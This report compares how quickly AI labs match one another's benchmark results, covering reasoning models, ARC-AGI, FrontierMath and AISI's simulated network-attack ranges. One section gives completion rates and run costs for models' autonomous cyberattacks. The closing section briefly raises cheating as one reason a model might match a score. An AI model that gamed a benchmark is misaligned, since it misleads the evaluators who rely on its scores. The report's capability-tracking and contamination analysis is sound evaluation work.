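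The method assumes that results we stop following early are as likely to be matched later as those we keep following. This assumption can easily fail for benchmarks, for example when a testing company retires one before the slowest labs have done well on it, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond.

Leaving out results that nobody has matched yet also makes recent delays look short, because any result from the past six months that has been matched was matched within six months. The threshold researchers avoided this kind of false trend by giving each gap the date of the open model that matched the result, not the date of the closed model that reached it first. Their figure of 8 to 10 months is therefore the typical length of the gaps that open models now close, and it would exclude any result that no open model ever reaches.

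### Delays lab by lab

This table shows how long each lab took to release a model that matched or exceeded GPT-4's score (126.2, March 2023) and GPT-5's score (150, August 2025) on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. A dash means that the index includes too few of the lab's early models for a fair estimate.

| Lab | Months to match GPT-4 | Months to match GPT-5 |
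|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| xAI | 21.0 | 6.4 |
| Z.ai | – | 8.0 |
| Meta | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | – | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Mistral | 16.4 | Not after 12.8 |
| MiniMax | – | Not after 12.8 |

Five of the ten labs had matched GPT-5 after eight months, and eight had after a year. A Kaplan–Meier calculation is unnecessary because the wait is measured from the same day for all ten labs, and the two that have not yet matched GPT-5 have already waited longer than any of the other eight did.

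Small differences in score can move these dates by months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, 0.03 points short of a match at 3.6 months. If a score within one point counts as a match, DeepSeek's delay falls from 11.8 months to 8.5. The GPT-4 column is also less precise than it appears, because the index lacks some early models. For example, it includes the December 2024 version of xAI's Grok-2 but not the original from August.

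For the seven labs with both figures, the median delay fell from 16 months for GPT-4 to 8 for GPT-5. This was at least partly because GPT-5 had a much smaller lead over its rivals, so the drop doesn't mean that labs now catch up twice as fast. Four months after GPT-4 came out, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored nearly seven points less. When GPT-5 came out, xAI's Grok 4 was already within about three points of it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within about four.

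### Labs that fell behind or disappeared

A lab that matches one result may not match the next. Mistral was about three and a half months behind the frontier when it released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024. Its best model in the index since then, Medium 3.5, was more than 16 months behind when it was released in April 2026. xAI was almost level with the leader in July 2025 and about six months behind in August 2026. Google led in November 2025, but by September 2026 its best score was about as high as Kimi K3's, six to seven months behind the frontier. These scores predate Google's Gemini 4.

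Meta fell much further behind and then recovered. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, a level the frontier had passed in September 2024. The index has no new Meta model for the next year. By the end of it Meta was almost 19 months behind, and an observer might reasonably have stopped counting it among the leading labs. Then Muse Spark scored 152.6 in April 2026, which cut the delay to less than five months.

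Besides OpenAI, Epoch AI's table lists 15 organisations with models from 2023. Seven of them later matched GPT-4, and five have matched GPT-5. The eight with no score as high as GPT-4's are 01.AI, Baichuan, Cerebras, Databricks, MosaicML, Salesforce, Stability AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Eight out of 15 overstates how often serious competitors fail, since several of these organisations built only small models and may never have aimed for GPT-4's level. Epoch AI's index is also incomplete, with no ECI score for Yi-Large, a larger model that 01.AI released in May 2024. Still, Baichuan and 01.AI were well-known Chinese start-ups, and a list of China's leading labs made in 2023 could easily have included them and left out Moonshot, whose first model in the index dates from July 2025. An average delay calculated from today's leading labs includes Moonshot but omits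 Baichuan and 01.AI, which have since fallen behind.

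## Four first results and who matched them

The time a lab takes to match another lab's result varies widely around the average. OpenAI matched one of Anthropic's best-known results in about three weeks, while Google took eleven months to match one of OpenAI's. Four cases help explain the difference: the first reasoning models, OpenAI's 2024 record on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, the simulated network attack The Last Ones, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

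### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that end in correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Other labs knew the approach worked, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, so those labs had to find their own way of doing it.

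Most of them found one quickly. The table shows when seven other labs first released a reasoning model, counting previews.

| Lab | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite (preview) | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B (preview) | November 2024 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |
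| Mistral | Magistral | June 2025 | 9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 19 |

Meta was by far the slowest. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 still answered without a long chain of reasoning. By August, such reasoning was so common that xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) called Grok 4 simply the company's "latest reasoning model".

Other labs did not need to know OpenAI's exact method to match its results. In December 2024, ARC Prize guessed in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, searched through many possible chains of thought while a second model judged them. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores, and published a simpler method based mainly on rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek reported little success with tree search. Any lab could then use the published method, but xAI and Anthropic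 released their models within five weeks of R1 and had probably started much earlier.

Building the same kind of model is easier than matching its scores. In April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) put the ceiling for typical systems that write a single chain of thought at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on its medium setting, and an earlier version had scored far higher.

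### ARC-AGI-1: a record from a model nobody could buy

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows about three examples of an input grid and the output it should produce. The test-taker has to work out the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%. Language models did very poorly. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

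On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle before submitting an answer. In a second run with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. That run used 5.7 billion tokens and about 172 times as much computation as the first.

The rules accept only two answers, so the system had to choose among its attempts, and it got no credit for a correct one it discarded. These scores are therefore not pass@6 and pass@1,024. OpenAI has not made public how it chose the answers.

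Four months later OpenAI released o3 to customers. The released version scored much lower, at 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium one. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the preview. It could also process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computation as the preview had used.

ARC Prize also tested the model at the high setting, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the preview's record, but the puzzles it finished tended to be the easier ones. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

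The table follows the scores over the next year. Costs are per puzzle.

| Model | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3, medium setting | April 2025 | 53% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 |
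| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |

Google was therefore the first other lab to match the record, eleven months after OpenAI set it. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) presumes the $44 figure for Deep Think, since Google had not announced a price. Google's model was also a preview. OpenAI took almost a year to offer customers a model that scored as well as the one it had shown. With 100 puzzles, the standard error at this level is about three points, so the three highest scores in the table are indistinguishable.

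Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% in late November 2025, above the preview's cheaper result but below its record. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that record in February 2026 with a score above 90%, fourteen months after OpenAI set it.

xAI's Grok 4 scored about 67% in July 2025. Two independent researchers, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, then used it in harnesses of their own and reached between 77% and 80%. That beat the preview's 75.7%, but it was not a result that xAI's model had achieved alone.

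For Chinese labs, the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, which is harder than the first version. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on it in CAISI's tests, more than Opus 4.5 had scored. V4 Pro would probably do well on the first version too, but this result doesn't establish that it would reach 87.5%.

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* compares the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro with the preview's roughly $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier, a reduction of about 390-fold. But OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize estimates its cost by multiplying the tokens it used by another model's price, currently that of o3-pro. An earlier estimate used the higher price of o1-pro and put the 6-attempt run at $200 per puzzle instead of $26. At o1-pro's price, the larger run would have cost around $35,000 per puzzle, and the reduction would have been about 3,000-fold.

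### What OpenAI had shown in December 2024

The preview's score showed that a language model could solve most of these puzzles, contrary to the claim that none could. The test puzzles were not public, so the model could not have memorised their answers from the web. The score also showed that more computation still helped at a level of difficulty where earlier models had solved almost nothing.

But it did not show what a model without special preparation could do. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist to teach test-takers basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had contributed.

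The released o3's score doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI said it had not trained that model directly on the puzzles, and the model scored lower. But it was also a different model and used less computation, so the drop could have had several causes.

The result also did not show that AI could do this work economically. By current estimates, even the cheaper run cost more than five times the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. With the larger budget, the preview still failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy.

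Systems other than language models could also get a high score. A large combination of programs from a public competition, all cheap to run, reached 81% on another hidden set of the puzzles. That combination would have been useless for other tasks, which is a reason to consider how a system gets its score as well as how high the score is.

Someone who asked in December 2024 whether other labs would soon match OpenAI could therefore have meant at least three things: matching the score at any price, matching it with a product on sale, or matching it without training on the puzzles. Google matched the score at any price in eleven months. Matching it with a product on sale took about a year. Whether any lab has matched it without training on the puzzles is now almost impossible to check, because the puzzles have been on the web for years and are probably in most labs' training data.

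### ARC-AGI-2 and harnesses that work for several labs

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the earlier format but uses harder puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each one. The released version of o3 scored below 3%. ARC Prize (2025) reports that by the end of the year Opus 4.5 led the commercial models with 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle.

Outsiders could get much higher scores from the same models. The company Poetiq built a harness that has the model propose a solution, check it against the examples in the puzzle, and revise it. This suits ARC-AGI because every puzzle comes with worked examples, and checking against them can expose a wrong rule before the model submits an answer. Chollet and colleagues verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

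Poetiq reported a similar score with Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. Labs' scores can converge without any work from the labs when an outsider finds a better way to use one lab's model and it also works on a rival's. When Poetiq switched to GPT-5.2, it reported 75%, compared with 60% for the average human test-taker, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq said it had made no changes specific to GPT-5.2. But the 75% was not a score on the official hidden puzzles, and one observer questioned whether the method would transfer to other tasks.

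The labs' own models soon caught up with the harnesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for six models, the highest being 84.6%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores had been below 3% about nineteen months earlier.

Labs had good reason to work on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported their scores in the documents they published with their models in 2025, so a low score would have made a lab look bad next to its rivals, which is not true of most benchmarks.

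### The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

Twenty-three days is too short to train a new model in response to a rival's announcement, so OpenAI must already have been developing its own. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, two labs at about the same general level would probably complete the attack at about the same time.

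GPT-5.5 also did about as well as Mythos Preview on separate hacking tasks. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, so GPT-5.5's two completions of The Last Ones were probably not just luck.

These are the published results for models that have completed the attack at least once:

| Model | Lab | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
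|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a common approximation for small samples that gives slightly narrower ranges than the exact method. The GPT-5.5 figure is slightly uncertain because AISI gave it as 3 of 10 in a later post, while OpenAI still gave 2 of 10 when it published the GPT-5.6 Sol result.

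All these models had up to 100 million tokens per run, and nobody was defending the network. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. As with ARC-AGI-1, the scores depend on how much the tester is willing to spend, but the sums are far smaller. AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than a fifth as much as a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle did with OpenAI's preview of o3.

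Kimi K3, which Moonshot released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was the first Chinese model to complete the attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average. If a match requires completing the attack in six of ten attempts instead of one, only OpenAI has matched the newer Mythos Preview.

Google and xAI seem to have no public result on The Last Ones, but that doesn't mean their models failed. When a member of Parliament asked about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok, a minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). Google might have matched Anthropic in May without the result becoming public. UK AISI and CAISI did not name the four closed models that had completed the attack by July.

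Success on The Last Ones has been a poor guide to success on similar tests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 runs but never completed Doing Life, a network of similar overall difficulty with more security features. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of its ten attempts. It also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no route planted by the designers.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's next two models solved Zero Energy in all 23 runs that weren't cut short. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. To match this result, another lab's model would have to succeed much more often than once in ten attempts,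 the rate that counts as a match on The Last Ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal, remember what it has learned and plan its moves. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored below 1%.

With the standard harness, OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, by November, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the same harness, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

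The order is different with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, where GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. The adapted harness raised its score by about 30 points, roughly four times the 7.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness.

Anthropic has matched OpenAI on the standard harness, but its 79% there is well short of OpenAI's best result of 100%. A harness adapted to Claude might close that gap, and without such a run the two labs' best results aren't comparable. Neither score shows which lab's model is better at unfamiliar games, since the standard harness may also suit Claude better.

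A harness is at least easy to copy. If the adapted harness helps mainly by letting the model keep track of what it has already tried, another lab could build something similar in weeks. If it depends on features that OpenAI trained into its models, copying it would help much less. Poetiq's experience with ARC-AGI-2 supports the first possibility, but those puzzles gave every model worked examples to check its answers against.

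These scores cover only two labs, so they don't show how close Google, xAI and the Chinese labs have come. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The o3 preview's 87.5%, which cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 puzzles, would not have qualified. A lab that matched a record by spending heavily could therefore be missing from the chart, and readers might assume it had failed.

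### What went with quick matching

OpenAI matched Anthropic on The Last Ones fastest, and three things probably helped. Both labs were at about the same general level of capability. AISI gave both models the same token limit, so Anthropic's result did not come from an unusually large budget. And a model needed only one completion, which is easy if it succeeds a fifth of the time.

Google took eleven months to match OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-1, which looks like the opposite case. OpenAI had used an unreleased model, special training and a very large number of attempts. No rival had much reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars repeating the result when a better model would soon do it for a small fraction of the price.

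The cost of the 1,024 attempts can't be the whole explanation. The cheaper run, with only 6 attempts, scored 75.7%, and no other lab's model matched that on its own until November 2025 either. The preview seems to have been well ahead of its rivals on these puzzles even without the extra computation. Its training on the public puzzles may be part of the reason. OpenAI also showed the model months before it had anything similar to sell, which may make the lead look longer than it would if measured from a normal release.

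Reasoning models are a case of a method spreading between labs. A lab could try the method on a small model first and get useful results without beating OpenAI's scores. This let many labs follow within months, but it also makes the case a weaker precedent for a forecast about a particular score.

If a first result needed far more computation than usual, how soon other labs match it depends largely on how fast costs fall, and on ARC-AGI-1 they fell several hundredfold in a year. If it needed a clever harness, rivals may be able to match it almost at once, provided that someone builds one for their models and the tester accepts it. If an ordinary run was enough, other labs at the same general level are probably close behind.

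These explanations are plausible for the four cases, but they don't establish what happens with benchmarks in general. All four cases are well known, partly because several labs competed over them. Journalists and researchers wrote about each new score, and testers such as ARC Prize and AISI were ready to run rival models. A first result that every other lab ignored would probably not have been included here. The cases also aren't independent, because OpenAI led in three of them, ARC Prize runs two of the tests, and the same few labs appear throughout.

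Even four cases drawn at random would be weak evidence of how often other labs match a first result. If they matched only half of all first results, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four cases ended in a match. A fair sample would require listing every first result in some period, including those on obscure benchmarks, and following each one for a fixed time.

One of AISI's own tests shows what such a list might add. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had failed. When OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave figures for The Last Ones and Doing Life but none for Cooling Tower. AISI built this test too, and Anthropic's result was only a few weeks newer, but far fewer people have asked whether anyone has matched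 it.

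## Whether a problem solved by one model is later solved by others

Two labs' models can both score 50% on a benchmark by solving opposite halves of it, so equal scores don't show that one model can solve the problems the other solved first. Showing this requires records of individual problems, and Epoch AI has kept some for FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. The best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026.

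### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath began in November 2024 with 300 original problems in three tiers. As the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) explains in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. Epoch AI added 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often by turning the results of a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer.

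Epoch AI keeps the answers hidden and has published only 12 of the problems. A model can run Python code while it works and submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer is typically a large integer or a complicated exact expression, so guessing almost never works. But the grader checks only the answer, so a model can earn the point with an incomplete argument. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, partly by relying on correct assumptions they had not justified.

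OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. No other lab has this access.

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do worse on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest. These results are some evidence against training on the solutions, but OpenAI might also gain from knowing every question in Tiers 1 to 3, which this comparison can't detect.

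### Thirty-two runs of one model

By October 2025, no model had solved more than 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run. To find out how many more problems models could solve, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and calculated its pass@N.

| Runs (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling N (points) |
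|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N grows in proportion to log N, so every doubling of N adds the same number of points. If that continued indefinitely, a model with enough attempts would solve everything. But for GPT-5, each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that pattern held, the doubling to 64 runs would add half a point and later doublings would add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

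Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out there being many unsolved problems that GPT-5 could solve with a little more luck, but very rare successes are harder to exclude. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten problems were like this, all 1,000 attempts would still fail about 38% of the time.

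### Pooling the runs of every model

Epoch AI then added 95 runs it had collected from other models. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, almost twice the best score for a single run.

Epoch AI proposed this pooled figure as a guide to what one model would soon solve reliably. A model that solves a problem even once can produce the right ideas, and further training may make it produce them consistently. This reasoning would not apply to a multiple-choice test, where a model could eventually get every answer by guessing. Epoch AI also estimated how high the pooled figure could rise without better models. It allowed 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, and 6 for all the other models. The resulting limit of about 70% was meant to be generous because it assumed none of these gains would overlap.

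The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. It concluded that if one model can solve a problem, another probably can too, which fits the common factor in models' scores. But three of the groups contained only OpenAI models, so a problem solved by two groups may have been solved only by one lab's models.

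Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think better shows the overlap between labs. It solved 29% of the problems in its only run, and all but two of those had also been solved in other groups, although those groups included some Google models. ChatGPT Agent stood out most, solving 14 problems that no other system had solved. It was the only system in the pool with web search, so the difference may have come from its tools.

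### What the next models solved

The table shows the records since then. The scores come from Epoch AI's tests, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The June and September scores are for a corrected version of FrontierMath with fewer problems.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 problems any model had ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | – | about 5% | 3 |
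| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 6 of 48 (13%) | 9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 38% | 9 of 48 (19%) | – |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 15 of 48 (31%) | 17 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | 18 of 48 (38%) | 20 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 87% | 36 of 41 (88%) | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 40 of 41 (98%) | All |

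For a few months, the number of Tier 4 problems solved by at least one model was a good predictor of the next record by a single model. Models had together solved nine problems by October, and in November Gemini 3 Pro solved nine in one run. The combined total was 17 in January, and in March GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18.

Models with the same score may have solved different problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports which problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January. Before that run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) and 4 of the other 35 (11%), so an earlier solve was a strong sign that it would succeed. This is weaker evidence about rival labs, because OpenAI's own earlier models were the first to solve some of the 13.

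The pool was not a useful upper limit on what later models could solve. As of March, no model had solved 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, yet three months later Fable 5 failed on only five of the 41 that remained. On Tiers 1 to 3 it scored 87%, well above the 70% limit that Epoch AI had estimated eight months earlier. Fable 5 didn't refute that estimate, which applied only to the models of October 2025.

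### Corrected and removed problems

Some of the jump in June came from changes to the test. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the problems, and mathematicians reviewed what the models flagged. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the audit dealt with errors in 42% of the original problems. Scores rose across models, but their ranking stayed about the same.

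Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, leaving 285 private problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 41 private problems.

The errors make the estimate from October 2025 harder to interpret. At the time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10%. In fact, about 43% of Tiers 1 to 3 needed correcting or removing, which is also the share that no model had solved. These weren't necessarily the same problems, but a model can't get credit for the right answer if the official answer is wrong, so some problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

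Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, which means it solved about 248 problems, at least 83 more than all the pooled runs had solved by October. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in the meantime, so the corrections could in principle account for all 83.

A firmer conclusion is possible for Tier 4, where Fable 5 solved 36 problems. At most 20 of these had been solved by March, and the audit had corrected at most 12. Fable 5 therefore solved at least four problems that no model had solved by March and that the audit left unchanged. The true number may be much higher.

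Grading faults can also hide which model solved a problem first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a problem whose grader had been rejecting correct answers. When Epoch AI fixed the grader in January 2026, it found that GPT-5 Pro had already solved the problem in an earlier run. Connection failures can likewise hide that a later model is able to solve a problem. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% counts three problems as wrong because the connection kept failing. If the model had solved all three, its score would have been 25%.

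### Whether rivals solve the same problems

On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 problems in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 in September. Astra must therefore have solved at least 35 of the 36 problems that Fable 5 had solved.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 also solved 36 problems, so it failed on at least four of the 40 that GPT-6 Astra solved. One of these, written by the mathematician Jay Pantone, was the only remaining problem that no model had solved before GPT-6 Astra. Models had previously used numerical shortcuts on Pantone's problems, but QbitAI reports that he found GPT-6 Astra's solution to this one quite close to his own.

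An earlier case is less certain. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no other model had solved, and did so in both of its runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had failed on it. Fable 5 missed so few problems that it has probably solved this one since, provided the problem survived the audit, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

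Sometimes a rival's model could already have solved the problem and nobody had asked it to. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* describes an open problem about networks whose links can join more than two points. Two people first solved it with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each:

| Model | Lab | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2 of 4 |
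| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | 0 of 4 |

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, before anyone had a solution, so the delay between labs in this case was a delay in testing. The failures are less informative, because four attempts are too few to rule out occasional success. Epoch AI later dropped the problem from its collection of open problems because it wasn't notable enough.

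Something similar happened after OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten major open problems. One was whether there are non-sofic groups, infinite algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain way. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved the result too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. But by then people knew which problem to pose and whether the answer was yes or no, a considerable hint that Astra didn't have.

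Open-weight models have a much poorer record on research problems. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and an academic team's harness built on it solved nine. At least one system solved each problem. The system built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved none, at a cost of about $2,000, compared with $36 for Astra. Reviewers judged the K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Ten problems and one K3 system are a small sample, but if K3 were nearly as good as Astra, its system would probably have solved at least one problem.

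### Problems that nobody had solved

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and got one attempt with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models resolved none.

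Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra extra attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved the same two conjectures every time, in six of six attempts and four of four. It resolved three more less reliably, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. The Anthropic models had only one attempt at each conjecture, so their failures don't show whether they could have matched Astra on the three harder ones.

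Astra failed on the other 63 conjectures, and on 56 of them it failed between two and five times. But by 29 October, people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least five of the 12 newly resolved conjectures were among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed on less than two months earlier.

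It will soon be harder to tell whether other labs can match these results, because later models may have been trained on the proofs. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so those models can still be tested on all 17 without having seen the answers.

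## Whether matching a score means matching the ability

A later model can recall the answers to any published test, just as it can recall a published proof. A model that matches another lab's score may have the same ability, or it may have been helped by remembered answers, faulty questions, luck or cheating. Researchers have checked for all four, mostly by retesting models with the suspected advantage removed.

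### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means a model's training data include test questions or close copies of them. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has seen neither set should do about equally well on both.

Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions by itself and remembers the answers to a share m of the old ones. If what it remembers has nothing to do with what it can solve, then:

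old score = a + (1 − a) × m

new score = a

gap = (1 − a) × m

If two models have each memorized the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions, one that could solve half of the questions without memorization gains 10 points, while one that could solve 95% gains only 1. The weaker model is 45 points behind in ability but only 36 behind in score. Equal contamination therefore makes followers look closer to the leader than they are.

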